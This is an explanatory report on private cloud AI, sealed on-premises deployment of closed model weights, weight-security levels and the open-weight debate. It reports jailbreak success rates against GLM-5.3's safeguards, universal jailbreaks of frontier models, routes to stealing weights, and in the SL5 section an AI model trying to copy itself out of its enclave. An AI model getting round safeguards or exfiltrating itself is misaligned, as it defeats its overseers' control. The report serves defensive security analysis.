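Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, also thinks TEEs alone are not enough. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) reports a talk in which he graded cloud AI from level 0, where users have only the operator's promises, to level 3, which requires public software, anonymous requests, and defences against side channels and hardware tampering. Apple wrote this scale, and its own features fit the top level neatly, but the scale is still a reasonable checklist for other services.

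### What inspectors have found

Apple has given outsiders more resources for examining its system than Google has. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a virtual research environment in which anyone with a suitable Mac can run and modify the server software. Apple pays up to $1 million for a remote attack that takes control of a PCC server, and up to $250,000 for access to a user's request data outside the protected system.

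A security researcher has already used these tools to find a serious flaw. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes the flaw, a bug in the program that sets up PCC servers. In the virtual environment, the researcher used it to write files with full administrative rights and to send operating data, including data about inference, to an outside machine. Apple paid $150,000 for the report. The bug was in the software Apple had published, so comparing hashes with the log could not have revealed it. But an outsider could find it because Apple had published the software, which ordinary cloud services don't do.

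Dittmar and colleagues examined the software on Macs and iPhones and found that it followed the published protocol. They saw no sign that earlier requests influenced later answers. However, they could use a "one-time" token between two and five times, and Apple's servers skipped some of the checks that its documents describe. The tokens also contained a value that could show which requests came from the same device, though only the server that processed a request received everything needed to make the link. None of this exposed the text of a prompt. The device determined automatically when to use the cloud, and the researchers found no setting that would restrict it to local models.

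Apple also commissions quarterly audits, which it says cover how it prepares and checks PCC servers and protects the information on them. The auditor expresses no opinion on Apple's AI services.

Anderson and colleagues' review of Google's service took 100 person-days and did not cover the AMD-based computing platform or the phone apps. They mainly concluded that the design protects users well against a rogue employee but not against Google as an organisation. For example, Google could have Borg Prime approve a modified server that copies prompts elsewhere. They also found that an attacker might sometimes identify users from the timing of traffic through the relay, although they considered this hard to exploit. Google replied that the number of simultaneous users makes such matching difficult. The service might therefore be acceptable to a hospital worried about a curious administrator but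 not to a journalist worried about secret government orders.

Meta offers a similar service, Private Processing, for AI features in WhatsApp. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues from a 12-week review, including eight of high severity. One was that the service did not ensure its attestations were fresh, so an attacker who had once obtained a server's key might have been able to keep using an old attestation. Meta has since fixed this. The idea behind these systems is fairly simple, but large companies with expert staff still get important details wrong.

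### Hiding the prompt with cryptography alone

Cryptography could in principle remove the need to trust the chip that runs the model. With homomorphic encryption, the server would work on the encrypted letter without having the key, and only the patient's phone could decrypt the result.

In multi-party computation, several independent companies share the work. The phone splits each number in the prompt into random-looking pieces and sends one piece to each company. If the number is 7 and the model has to multiply it by 3, the phone could send 19 to one company and −12 to another. They would return 57 and −36, which add up to 21, and neither company would learn that the number was 7. Real systems choose the pieces at random from a very large range. Each company can multiply its piece by a known weight on its own, but a language model also has steps that the companies cannot carry out separately,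 and for these they have to exchange a great deal of data. Privacy fails if enough companies pool their pieces.

A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator prove that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the weights. This would expose a provider that substituted a cheaper model, but it would not hide the prompt, because the operator could still read it while computing the answer and the proof.

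Speed is the main obstacle. *OpenPcc* cites THOR, a system that runs language models under homomorphic encryption on GPUs at about 0.2 tokens per second. An answer of 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, would take almost 11 minutes. The *OpenPcc* prototype, which generated 88 tokens per second for a single user, would take about a second and a half. The systems ran different models, so the comparison is rough. SPRINT, which combines multi-party computation with random noise, requires each model to be trained further before use. Anderson and colleagues note that these techniques can already handle simple jobs such as producing a digital signature, but that modern inference takes millions to billions of times more computation. Zero-knowledge proofs are slow too, since the operator has to run the model and then do much more work to construct the proof.

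Encrypting the prompt also leaves other information exposed, such as who sent a request and when. A purely cryptographic service would still need something like Apple's relay to hide its users' identities.

Cryptography is already useful for narrower tasks. According to the contents page that ConductAtlas recorded, Apple's visual search uses private information retrieval, which fetches a record from a database without revealing which record it was. PCC can therefore consult servers outside its protected system without revealing the user's search to them.

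## The case for closed models sealed inside the customer's hardware

Even a well-designed attested cloud service requires a hospital to send its patients' letters to someone else's building. The hospital could avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own hardware, but it may want a model whose developer won't publish the weights. Advocates of sealed deployment would install the closed model on a server in the hospital, with the weights protected so that staff cannot read them. This would keep the letters in the hospital and the weights secret without requiring either party to trust the other's employees.

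Most of the advocates sell the equipment. NVIDIA adds that customers with heavy workloads would depend less on metered cloud services and could predict their costs better. Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* (2025) claims that privacy laws such as America's HIPAA and Europe's GDPR prevent data from leaving the building. This overstates both laws, which let hospitals use cloud providers under certain conditions. But some banks, ministries and hospitals have stricter rules of their own, which are easier to follow when the model runs on their premises.

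### Two secrets on one machine

Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide confidential inference into protecting the user's data and protecting the model's weights. Users need a channel to the model that nobody else can read, including whoever operates the machine. The developer needs to deliver the weights to the inference program without exposing them to anything else on the machine. A system can protect either one without the other, and each needs its own design because prompts and weights reach the machine by different routes.

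Moving the machine into the hospital makes the data easier to protect. The hospital is its own operator, so it can decrypt letters at its own gateway instead of keeping them encrypted all the way to the TEE. But the developer's software still reads every letter, so the hospital has to trust the developer unless it can check what the software does. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting the data's owner verify that the software is an inference program and doesn't save or copy the data.

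Protecting the weights becomes harder because the customer, whom the developer wants to keep from reading them, owns the hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose a design in which the TEE runs a general-purpose loader, a program that can decrypt and run many different models. The loader must contain no secrets, since customers could take it apart and find them. The developer can therefore let customers read the loader's source code without giving away the weights.

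### How the weights arrive and unlock

NVIDIA's reference architecture, a blueprint for other companies, puts the model in a confidential virtual machine. This is a computer implemented in software that runs inside a TEE on the customer's server. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes how the virtual machine gets the weights.

The developer builds and signs the virtual machine's software image, encrypts the weights and writes a key-release policy. This policy specifies the hardware and software a machine must have to receive the decryption key. The developer then loads the key and the policy into a key service on the customer's premises. The encrypted weights can sit on ordinary storage.

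When the hospital starts the virtual machine, a verifier sends it a fresh random number. The virtual machine collects attestation evidence about the processor, the GPU and its own software, tied to that number so that nobody can replay an old response. The verifier rejects the evidence if, for example, the firmware is unexpected or someone has disabled a security feature. If everything matches the policy, the key service sends the key over an encrypted connection. The virtual machine then decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering requests.

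*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that an NVIDIA GPU's confidential computing protection works only alongside a processor that can run confidential virtual machines, such as an Intel chip with TDX or an AMD chip with SEV. NVIDIA advertises a best case of 98% of the speed of an unprotected system.

Customers and developers can test the key-release system before they trust it with real weights. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* suggests starting with a harmless sample key. Testers then alter the software image, change the launch settings or take the GPU out of its protected mode, and confirm that the virtual machine gets no key.

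The location of the key service is a weak point. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if anyone but the developer controls the service, and only software rules protect it, that party could use it to decrypt the weights. NVIDIA's design puts the service in the customer's building, so it needs strong hardware protection of its own. For models that require RAND's two highest security levels, Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that the key service effectively has to run inside the TEE.

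They also point out that someone who steals encrypted weights can store them and wait for the key to leak or the encryption to fail. In a sealed deployment, every customer has an encrypted copy from the first day.

### Who controls what

Under NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the hospital decides which letters go in, where the answers go and which records to keep. The developer sets the conditions for releasing the key and never needs access to the hospital's network or logs.

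| | Customer | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Chooses what to send and where answers go | Should see neither |
| Logs | Decides what to keep and for how long | Supplies software that could record prompts |
| Weights | Stores encrypted files | Sets the conditions for decrypting them |
| Updates | Maintains the server around the virtual machine | Builds and approves each new software image |
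| Availability | Can switch the server off or disconnect it | Can change the policy so that the key service refuses the key |

The developer's image should contain only what inference needs, with remote login disabled. According to NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, any change to the measured software, even to a driver, requires new approval before the model's key is released.

The same applies to some of the customer's own maintenance. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* notes that updating the server's firmware can change the attestation evidence. If the hospital's technicians install a routine update before anyone has added the new values to the policy, the model may not start.

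### Gemini and Grok on customers' premises

Google already sells closed models in this form through Google Distributed Cloud, which runs Google's cloud software on machines at a customer's site. Sambi (2026), the Google vice-president in charge of the product, describes an air-gapped version, which has no outside connection and runs on hardware that Google supplies. Google also offers a connected version. SC Media lists three Singaporean government agencies and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI among the early adopters.

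According to Google Cloud's *how it works*, a customer running Gemini on the connected version buys a Dell server with eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs, two 64-core Intel processors and 2 TB of memory. The server has six power supplies, each rated for about as much power as an electric kettle uses. Google Cloud's *Installation requirements* specifies the parts down to the heatsink, and a Google technician visits to install the software. The only model available is Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model from Google's faster and cheaper line, with a limit of 128,000 tokens.

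Prompts stay on the customer's network, but the server needs a constant internet connection to keep proving its state to Google. If this "heartbeat" stops for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it returns. An afternoon-long internet outage at a hospital would therefore also shut down its local model.

In May 2026 NVIDIA announced a preview of Gemini 3.0 on Dell's XE9780 server, which uses NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs. Techzine's *Dell announces AI Factory expansions at Dell Technologies World* identifies the model as Gemini 3 Flash, with a context window of more than a million tokens.

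Dell describes a single licence per server with no charge per token, but does not state the price. Most small organisations could not afford the hardware alone, since a server with eight data-centre GPUs costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. The flat licence best suits a customer that keeps the server busy all day.

The cloud company Cirrascale also sells Gemini as an air-gapped appliance. VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) describes a Dell-made machine with eight NVIDIA GPUs, and its headline adds that the model can "vanish when you pull the plug". Cirrascale mentions no self-disabling feature on its product page. The likeliest explanation is ordinary memory encryption, with the readable weights held only in protected memory and lost when the power goes off. An encrypted copy can remain on the disk, but the machine would have to pass attestation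 and obtain the key again before using that copy.

Buyers should also check whose premises "on-premises" refers to. Cirrascale promises Gemini on the customer's own infrastructure, but on the same page it describes the model as running inside Cirrascale's. If Cirrascale holds the machine, the hospital again needs encryption to keep the operator from reading its letters.

Dell has a similar arrangement with SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models. Dell (2026) named SpaceXAI among its partners in May, and DataCentreNews UK reported that the companies would offer Grok entirely on the customer's premises or in a hybrid form. NVIDIA now presents the partnership as a success story in which NVIDIA technology protects the weights on Blackwell GPUs, but it names no customer. Dell's announcement also included OpenAI, but OpenAI's part was to connect Codex, its coding agent, to data on Dell's systems,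 which does not require OpenAI to hand over any weights.

The case for sealing is weaker because customers who can afford these servers can also run large open-weight models on them. Dell's *Choice Without Compromise* lists several that the company offers for its hardware, including DeepSeek-V4, GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI found that open models lag closed ones by only a short time, so a recent open model may well be better than Gemini 2.5 Flash. A sealed model is worth the trouble only if the developer ships something close to its best model and keeps it up to date.

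### Keys and updates without a connection

An air-gapped server cannot get a key from the developer or check with NVIDIA that a chip's certificate is still valid. NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* shows that even a verifier on the customer's machine normally relies on two NVIDIA cloud services, one that supplies reference measurements for genuine GPU firmware and one that identifies revoked certificates. For isolated sites, NVIDIA offers Trust Outpost, which stores this information on the premises. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* notes that customers need an agreement with the company to use it. If the key service is also on site, the server can restart and unlock its weights without the internet.

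Installing a new version of the model takes more work. Someone has to bring in the encrypted weights, the new software image and its expected measurements, presumably on a physical drive, and then update the key-release policy. The developer also has to make sure the old key no longer works.

Unless the developer blocks flawed versions, a customer could keep an old version whose software has a known flaw, start it with a valid key and use the flaw to extract the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "bring your own vulnerable enclave" attack. A developer can quickly block a flawed version on a connected machine, but on an isolated machine the old policy, which still allows that version, remains in force until someone visits or the customer installs an update.

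The developer could give each key an expiry date, but then the model would stop if the next key arrived late. A shorter expiry period leaves less time to exploit a flaw but makes the customer more dependent on the developer. Google's half-hour limit for connected servers favours the developer.

### A machine that obeys its vendor

People who own a computer can normally inspect and change any software on it. A sealed server is built to prevent this, and critics can fairly object. The hospital pays for the machine and its electricity, but its administrators cannot inspect the part that processes patients' letters. The developer can also disable the model by withholding the key.

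Another NVIDIA mode, Confidential Bare-Metal, gives the developer even more control. The developer runs all the software on a dedicated machine, and the machine's owner stays outside the trust boundary.

The seal could also hide a developer's misconduct from the customer. NVIDIA acknowledges that its virtual-machine design does not protect customers against a malicious image from the developer or an application that records their prompts. Reading the source code isn't enough if the developer alone builds the program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the customer rebuild the program and compare the results, or that both sides use one from an independent party. NVIDIA treats source review and reproducible builds as extras that some customers may demand, so a hospital that wants them should put them in the contract.

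The best reply is that the hospital still controls the network. Its firewall can block every connection except those to the key service and other approved addresses, and an air-gapped server cannot send anything out. A customer of an ordinary cloud service cannot restrict the operator's connections in this way.

If the server is connected to the attestation service, the hospital can see how much encrypted traffic goes there but cannot read it, and so cannot rule out that it contains patient data. Limiting the volume would prevent the theft of a whole archive, but a single diagnosis could still leak because it fits into a few bytes.

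The reply is therefore convincing on privacy if the server is air-gapped, and fairly convincing if the hospital closely monitors the server's connections. It doesn't resolve the complaint about control, so a hospital that needs a model nobody can switch off remotely should choose one with open weights.

### Why there is no version for the home

The required chips are server parts. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* lists the H100, H200 and B200 data-centre GPUs and the Server Edition of the RTX PRO 6000, along with AMD EPYC and Intel Xeon processors. The list does not include GeForce gaming cards, the workstation edition of the RTX PRO 6000 or any ordinary desktop processor, so a gaming PC has neither a supported GPU nor a supported processor.

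The RTX PRO 6000 looks like the most realistic option for a small office, but the configuration NVIDIA tested has eight of these cards and about 1.5 TB of system memory. The *Release Notes* for NVIDIA's related container-based design list support for only one such card per protected virtual machine, so a sealed model in that design would have to fit in the card's 96 GB of memory. The office would also need someone who can maintain the software. Ubuntu 24.04, a widely used version of Linux, needs special packages before it can run confidential virtual machines.

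A personal version would need an affordable processor and GPU that can attest their state and keep their memory encrypted, or a single chip that does the work of both. It would also need a key service that can recognise a huge variety of home machines. Google avoids that problem by approving only one hardware configuration.

Even with suitable chips, developers would have reason to hesitate before putting their models on customers' hardware. Every machine would hold the same weights, so extracting them from one would expose the model everywhere. Separate keys for each machine would limit the damage from a stolen key, but would not help once someone had the unencrypted weights. Home users would also have unlimited time to try the physical attacks that chip makers don't promise to stop.

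Developers already ship small closed models to individuals. Google's Gemini Nano runs on Android phones and in the Chrome browser, and Apple puts a model with about 3 billion weights on iPhones and Macs. Apps send prompts to these models through the operating system or the browser and receive answers without handling the weights. This protects the weights from apps better than from a determined device owner. In 2024 enthusiasts copied Gemini Nano's weights out of a test version of Chrome and posted them online, and Google kept shipping the model. A company can tolerate such a leak when the model is small, soon replaced and much weaker than the ones it charges for.

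## The case for keeping the strongest weights in guarded data centres

The theft or leak of a developer's strongest model would be far more serious than the Gemini Nano leak, and some security researchers and AI developers want to keep the weights of such models in a few heavily protected buildings. They mostly don't object to small models on laptops. In a July 2026 Anthropic statement, chief executive Dario Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Supporters of guarded data centres worry about models that could help someone break into computer systems or make a biological weapon, and about models so valuable that a foreign state would try very hard to steal them.

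### Why a leak is permanent

After launch, the developer of a closed model can still fix a fault for all users at once, look for signs of misuse and close accounts, but only because every request passes through the developer's servers. Someone who steals the weights, or downloads published ones, can run the model elsewhere without these controls, and nobody can withdraw the copies. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model and arguably two, citing Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral.

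Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests. This training is part of the weights, but anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model until it stops refusing. Fine-tuning is often unnecessary. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, and never worked against safeguarded Claude models. They published this for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai. But outside observers had similar concerns about the previous version, GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a security consultant who saw hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could get around its limits.

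Closed models have weak safeguards too. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (general-purpose ways of defeating a model's safeguards) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google can at least patch these weaknesses.

Every extra copy of secret weights also gives thieves another target. Suppose each site has a 1% chance of having its copy stolen in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft across n sites is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 1% for one site, about 10% for ten and 63% for a hundred. The 1% is invented, and real sites aren't independent, because one flaw in a shared design could expose them all. But the calculation shows why people who want to protect the weights worry about sealed deployments, which put the same weights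 on every customer's machine.

### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

RAND's 2024 report is still the usual starting point for discussing how to protect weights. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff from leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways an attacker could reach the weights, sorted into nine groups. Attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods against other kinds of real systems.

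| Group | Routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw in software that the company has not updated |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining access controls | 4 | Using a back door in a security product |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Training an imitation on the model's answers |
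| Reaching isolated data or networks | 3 | Picking up signals that leak from equipment |
| Physical access | 7 | Planting a device, or an armed break-in |
| Supply chain | 3 | Tampering with equipment that the company buys |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing or blackmailing an employee |

Strong protection against one group of attack routes does not make up for a gap in another. Some routes are also cheaper and more ordinary than expected. A USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device costs $180. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The software's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier.

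RAND then sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and skill, and defines each security level by the class it should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, regular updates, access logs, a reputable cloud provider |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, encryption keys in a management system, guarded buildings, a record of every copy, outside reviews |
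| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees | A few central copies on dedicated machines, software that makes copying difficult, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, TEEs, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, formally verified hardware, eight independent layers |

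The last two classes differ mainly in priority. Leading states can run operations of the fourth class more than a hundred times a year, but they give only a handful of operations the resources of the fifth. RAND judged eight of the 38 routes feasible only for these two classes, so a company that has prepared for criminals may never have considered those eight.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed much more about state attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some wanting to reduce the number to the low tens. RAND suspects that its estimates understate the danger, because most state operations never become public. The estimates also predate AI that can build complex exploits by itself,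 which has probably put some routes of attack within reach of weaker attackers.

There was strong agreement that trusted execution environments (TEEs) would be a major improvement for protecting weights. A developer could therefore use the same hardware feature to guard weights and to run an attested cloud service.

### What an SL5 data centre would look like

In 2024 RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, dated March 2026, covers the parts that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. The non-profit task force behind it wants leading developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The standard is mainly meant for companies whose models are close to doing AI research on their own.

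The weights would be stored in "weight enclaves", small networks that contain only the weights and the systems that need direct access to them, such as those for training and inference. Each enclave would be in one building, inside a larger network with no connection to the outside world. A developer could have several enclaves but could not link them directly, so any large transfer would have to travel on encrypted drives. This would leave few places where a thief could find the weights.

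Only code that has passed testing and carries a valid signature may run inside an enclave, and researchers cannot open an interactive programming session there. Someone who takes over a researcher's account therefore cannot simply write a program that copies the weights. Researchers and AI agents can still try out less thoroughly checked code, but only in the surrounding network.

The most distinctive requirement is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. It relies on the weights being far larger than the answers people need from the model. If the weights take up 2 terabytes, an ordinary 10-gigabit-per-second connection could carry them out in under half an hour. At 100 kilobytes per second, this would take about 231 days. That speed is still enough for roughly 25,000 tokens of plain text per second, so several hundred researchers or agents could use the model at once.

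The limit works even if every other defence fails and nobody notices the theft. It also applies to an AI model that tries to copy itself out, which Thiergart and colleagues treat as another kind of insider threat. But the limit only delays theft. A thief in this example could first quantize the weights from 16 bits to four, which would cut the wait to about two months. The standard therefore asks for traffic monitoring as well. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would be ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work.

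The buildings would resemble those that governments use for secret intelligence. They have no windows unless safety rules require them, and staff enter through pairs of interlocking doors. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are forbidden, and shielded racks stop the computers from leaking radio signals. At least two people with the highest clearance must always be present and must escort everyone else, including repair technicians.

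Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that a private company cannot vet its employees as thoroughly as a government can, and that nobody can reliably detect data designed to sabotage a model. They also say that suitable chips don't exist yet, partly because NVIDIA's GPUs still rely on a separate processor for some of their protection.

The SL5 network has no outside connections, so it could not serve the public. A patient with a hospital letter needs a model they can reach over the internet, and RAND thinks such a service could not meet SL5 without new hardware. For the models people use, a "guarded data centre" therefore means one with weaker security than SL5.

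Developers say little about how far their security falls short of SL5. In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls to protect its weights, including early limits on outgoing bandwidth, and said they were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. That level of protection corresponds roughly to SL3. Security chiefs at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, but this doesn't mean they endorse all of it or that their companies have adopted it.

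### What GLM-5.3 has shown so far

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find a software flaw and build a complete exploit (a program that uses the flaw to break in) without human help. Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Restricting Mythos Preview therefore gave defenders a head start of about four months.

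Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities. At first, the company let only selected security partners use the model in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But it then released the weights, and GLM-5.3 now runs on a pair of desktop workstations.

The best public evidence of what this makes possible comes from Epoch AI. Software makers often publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit this delay in the Firefox browser. They tried to imitate an unsophisticated attacker, gave the model only information that was public when each version came out, and allowed it up to 48 hours per version. GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released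 between 17 September and 26 October 2026, for about $1,000 of computing each, and none of the providers' safeguards intervened. A user could have lost private files just by opening the attacker's web page.

The $1,000 excludes preparation. The researchers spent over $100,000 on Firefox, including a realistic test environment and early trials, and a criminal starting from nothing would have to pay for some of that too. They spent about as much on Google's Chrome browser without success, but they don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe. They also make no claim about whether open models will help attackers more than defenders overall. They did help defenders by reporting a previously unknown flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October.

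Guarding closed weights more carefully would not have prevented any of these attacks, because the model was already public. The study supports testing the next open model before its release, and shortening the delay between fixes and updates, as Ament and colleagues recommend.

Blanco also reports a counterargument from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. By 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights were released, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, and Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks counts against predictions of an immediate wave. It is weaker evidence against slower or hidden harm, because an attacker who runs the model privately leaves no log with a provider and the victim may never learn which model was used.

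### The case for releasing weights anyway

Advocates of open weights argue that guarding a model protects only a short lead. Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on narrow cyber tasks as a Claude model from February. But AISI sees the gap as time for cyber defenders to use the best closed models before others get similar capabilities with fewer safeguards.

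A rival can also catch up without stealing any weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a companion to RAND's report on weights, points out that a valuable research idea may fit into a few lines of code or a brief conversation. A limit on outgoing data would not stop it. Rivals can also train on a closed model's answers, a technique called distillation, though this doesn't seem to account for all their progress. Lawfare reports that OpenAI's Dean Ball wrote that distillation could not explain away the performance of Kimi K3, another Chinese open model.

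A second argument is that defenders need strong models they can run themselves. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during an accidental breach by OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more, but a critic quoted in The Next Web calls this overstated. The security company Graphistry told Axios that GLM-5.2 was the first open model it would recommend for cybersecurity work close to the level of the best closed models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya adds in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) that professionals use open models for authorised security testing and for analysing sensitive data.

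Many defenders of open weights share Zuckerberg's worry about the concentration of power. If only a few companies hold the strongest weights, outside researchers can study the models only as far as those companies allow. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, says that losing access to Chinese open models would be a big problem for research. Mishcon de Reya considers the cybersecurity concerns credible but warns that restrictions could favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers.

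Both sides have commercial interests. According to an unnamed source quoted by Lawfare, every few months leading AI companies or their allies lobby the US administration to ban open-weight models. In July 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of NVIDIA, which sells the chips that run these models, led an open letter urging Washington not to restrict them. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed the letter and that Anthropic was the only leading developer to decline.

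### Testing instead of a ban

Amodei's July statement responded to that letter. In it, he says that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that stopping American businesses from using Chinese ones would do little for security because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt.

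Amodei agrees with the letter that open weights increase competition and give customers more control, but doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The main worry is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, whereas a vaccine takes years to develop and distribute. If that is right, a head start of a few months would not be nearly enough, and one company's guarded data centre would achieve little unless other developers also held back similar models. Amodei accepts this and says testing would have to be global and include China.

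The statement leaves open what should happen to a model that fails. The developer of a closed model could add safeguards and try again, or restrict access. For an open model, the obvious remedy would be to withhold the weights, so a testing rule could work as a ban on the most capable open models even if it applied equally to closed ones. Anthropic has supported a Massachusetts bill that would require independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months. A repeat test could lead a developer to repair or withdraw a closed model, but it would come too late for weights that people had already downloaded.

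### What evidence would settle the dispute

Anthropic says that rigorous testing before release should determine whether open models are riskier. By that standard, it should accept the release of a strong model if testers who are free to fine-tune it still cannot get dangerous help from it. Testers need that freedom because attackers can modify the model too. Anthropic and the company AE Studio are researching training methods that might produce models that pass such a test.

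Lambert's argument relies on the absence of serious attacks, so a major attack traced to an open model should count heavily against it, provided investigators could also show that the attackers could not have done the same with a jailbroken closed model or older tools. Defenders of openness could strengthen their case with evidence that broad access leads companies to find and fix flaws faster than criminals exploit them. Epoch AI's study covers only the criminals' side of that comparison.

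None of this evidence is conclusive yet. There is still a good argument for testing the strongest models before publishing their weights, because a developer can release weights later but cannot recall a dangerous model once it is out. Delay also hurts defenders and researchers, so the argument supports testing with a deadline better than withholding the weights indefinitely. The argument hardly applies to models the size of Muse Glimmer, which are far weaker than the ones in dispute.

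## What one machine can hold, and how fast it answers

Local models can replace cloud services only if an affordable machine can hold a good model and answer quickly enough for its owner. Anyone can estimate how large a model a machine can hold and how fast it will answer from its specification sheet, which lists how much memory the processor can use and how many gigabytes it can read from that memory each second (the memory bandwidth).

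### How much memory a model needs

The memory has to hold the weights and the KV cache. Together they need roughly

P × w + 2 × L × H × D × S × b

bytes, where P is the number of weights and w the bytes per weight. The rest is the cache formula given earlier, with L layers, H key-value heads, D numbers per head, S tokens and b bytes per number.

Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026) includes tests of Qwen 3.8 27B, whose 27 billion weights take up 54 GB at 16 bits (2 bytes) each. With a context of 65,536 tokens, the model used up to 68 GB, so the cache and temporary data added about 14 GB. At four bits per weight, the same model would need 13.5 GB in theory, but the actual files are 17 to 19 GB, which is small enough to fit on a gaming GPU.

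With a long enough prompt, the cache can take up more memory than the weights. The 70-billion-weight model in the earlier example caches 320 KiB per token. Its weights take up about 38 GB at four bits, and the cache for 128,000 tokens takes 42 GB. At 1,048,576 tokens, the longest context that some new models accept, the cache would need 344 GB.

### How fast it can write

Decode rereads the active weights and the cache for every token, so memory bandwidth sets a ceiling on its speed:

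tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Apple's M5 Ultra, the chip in its most powerful desktop computer, reads 1.2 TB per second. With a model whose weights take up 54 GB, it can generate at most 1,200 ÷ 54, or about 22, tokens per second. NVIDIA's RTX 5090, a gaming GPU, has 32 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 1.8 TB per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond*. A four-bit version of the same model takes up 18.8 GB on this GPU, so the limit is about 96 tokens per second.

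Real machines come fairly close to these ceilings. The documentation for gittensor-model-hub's four-bit *Qwen3.8 27B NVFP4* reports 80.6 tokens per second on the RTX 5090. Bartlett (2026), in *Your GPU Is Mostly Waiting*, measured about 44 on an RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020. A user-uploaded result, oMLX's *Qwen3___5-27B-mxfp8*, comes from Apple's older M3 Ultra.

| Machine | Model | Read per token | Ceiling (tokens/s) | Measured (tokens/s) |
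|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | Qwen 3.8 27B, 4 bits | 18.8 GB | 96 | 80.6 |
| RTX 3090 | Qwen 3.5 27B, 4 bits | 17.1 GB | 55 | 44 |
| M3 Ultra | Qwen 3.5 27B, 8 bits | 28.4 GB | 29 | 21.3 |
| M5 Ultra | Qwen 3.8 27B, 16 bits | 54 GB | 22 | 16 to 19 (estimate) |

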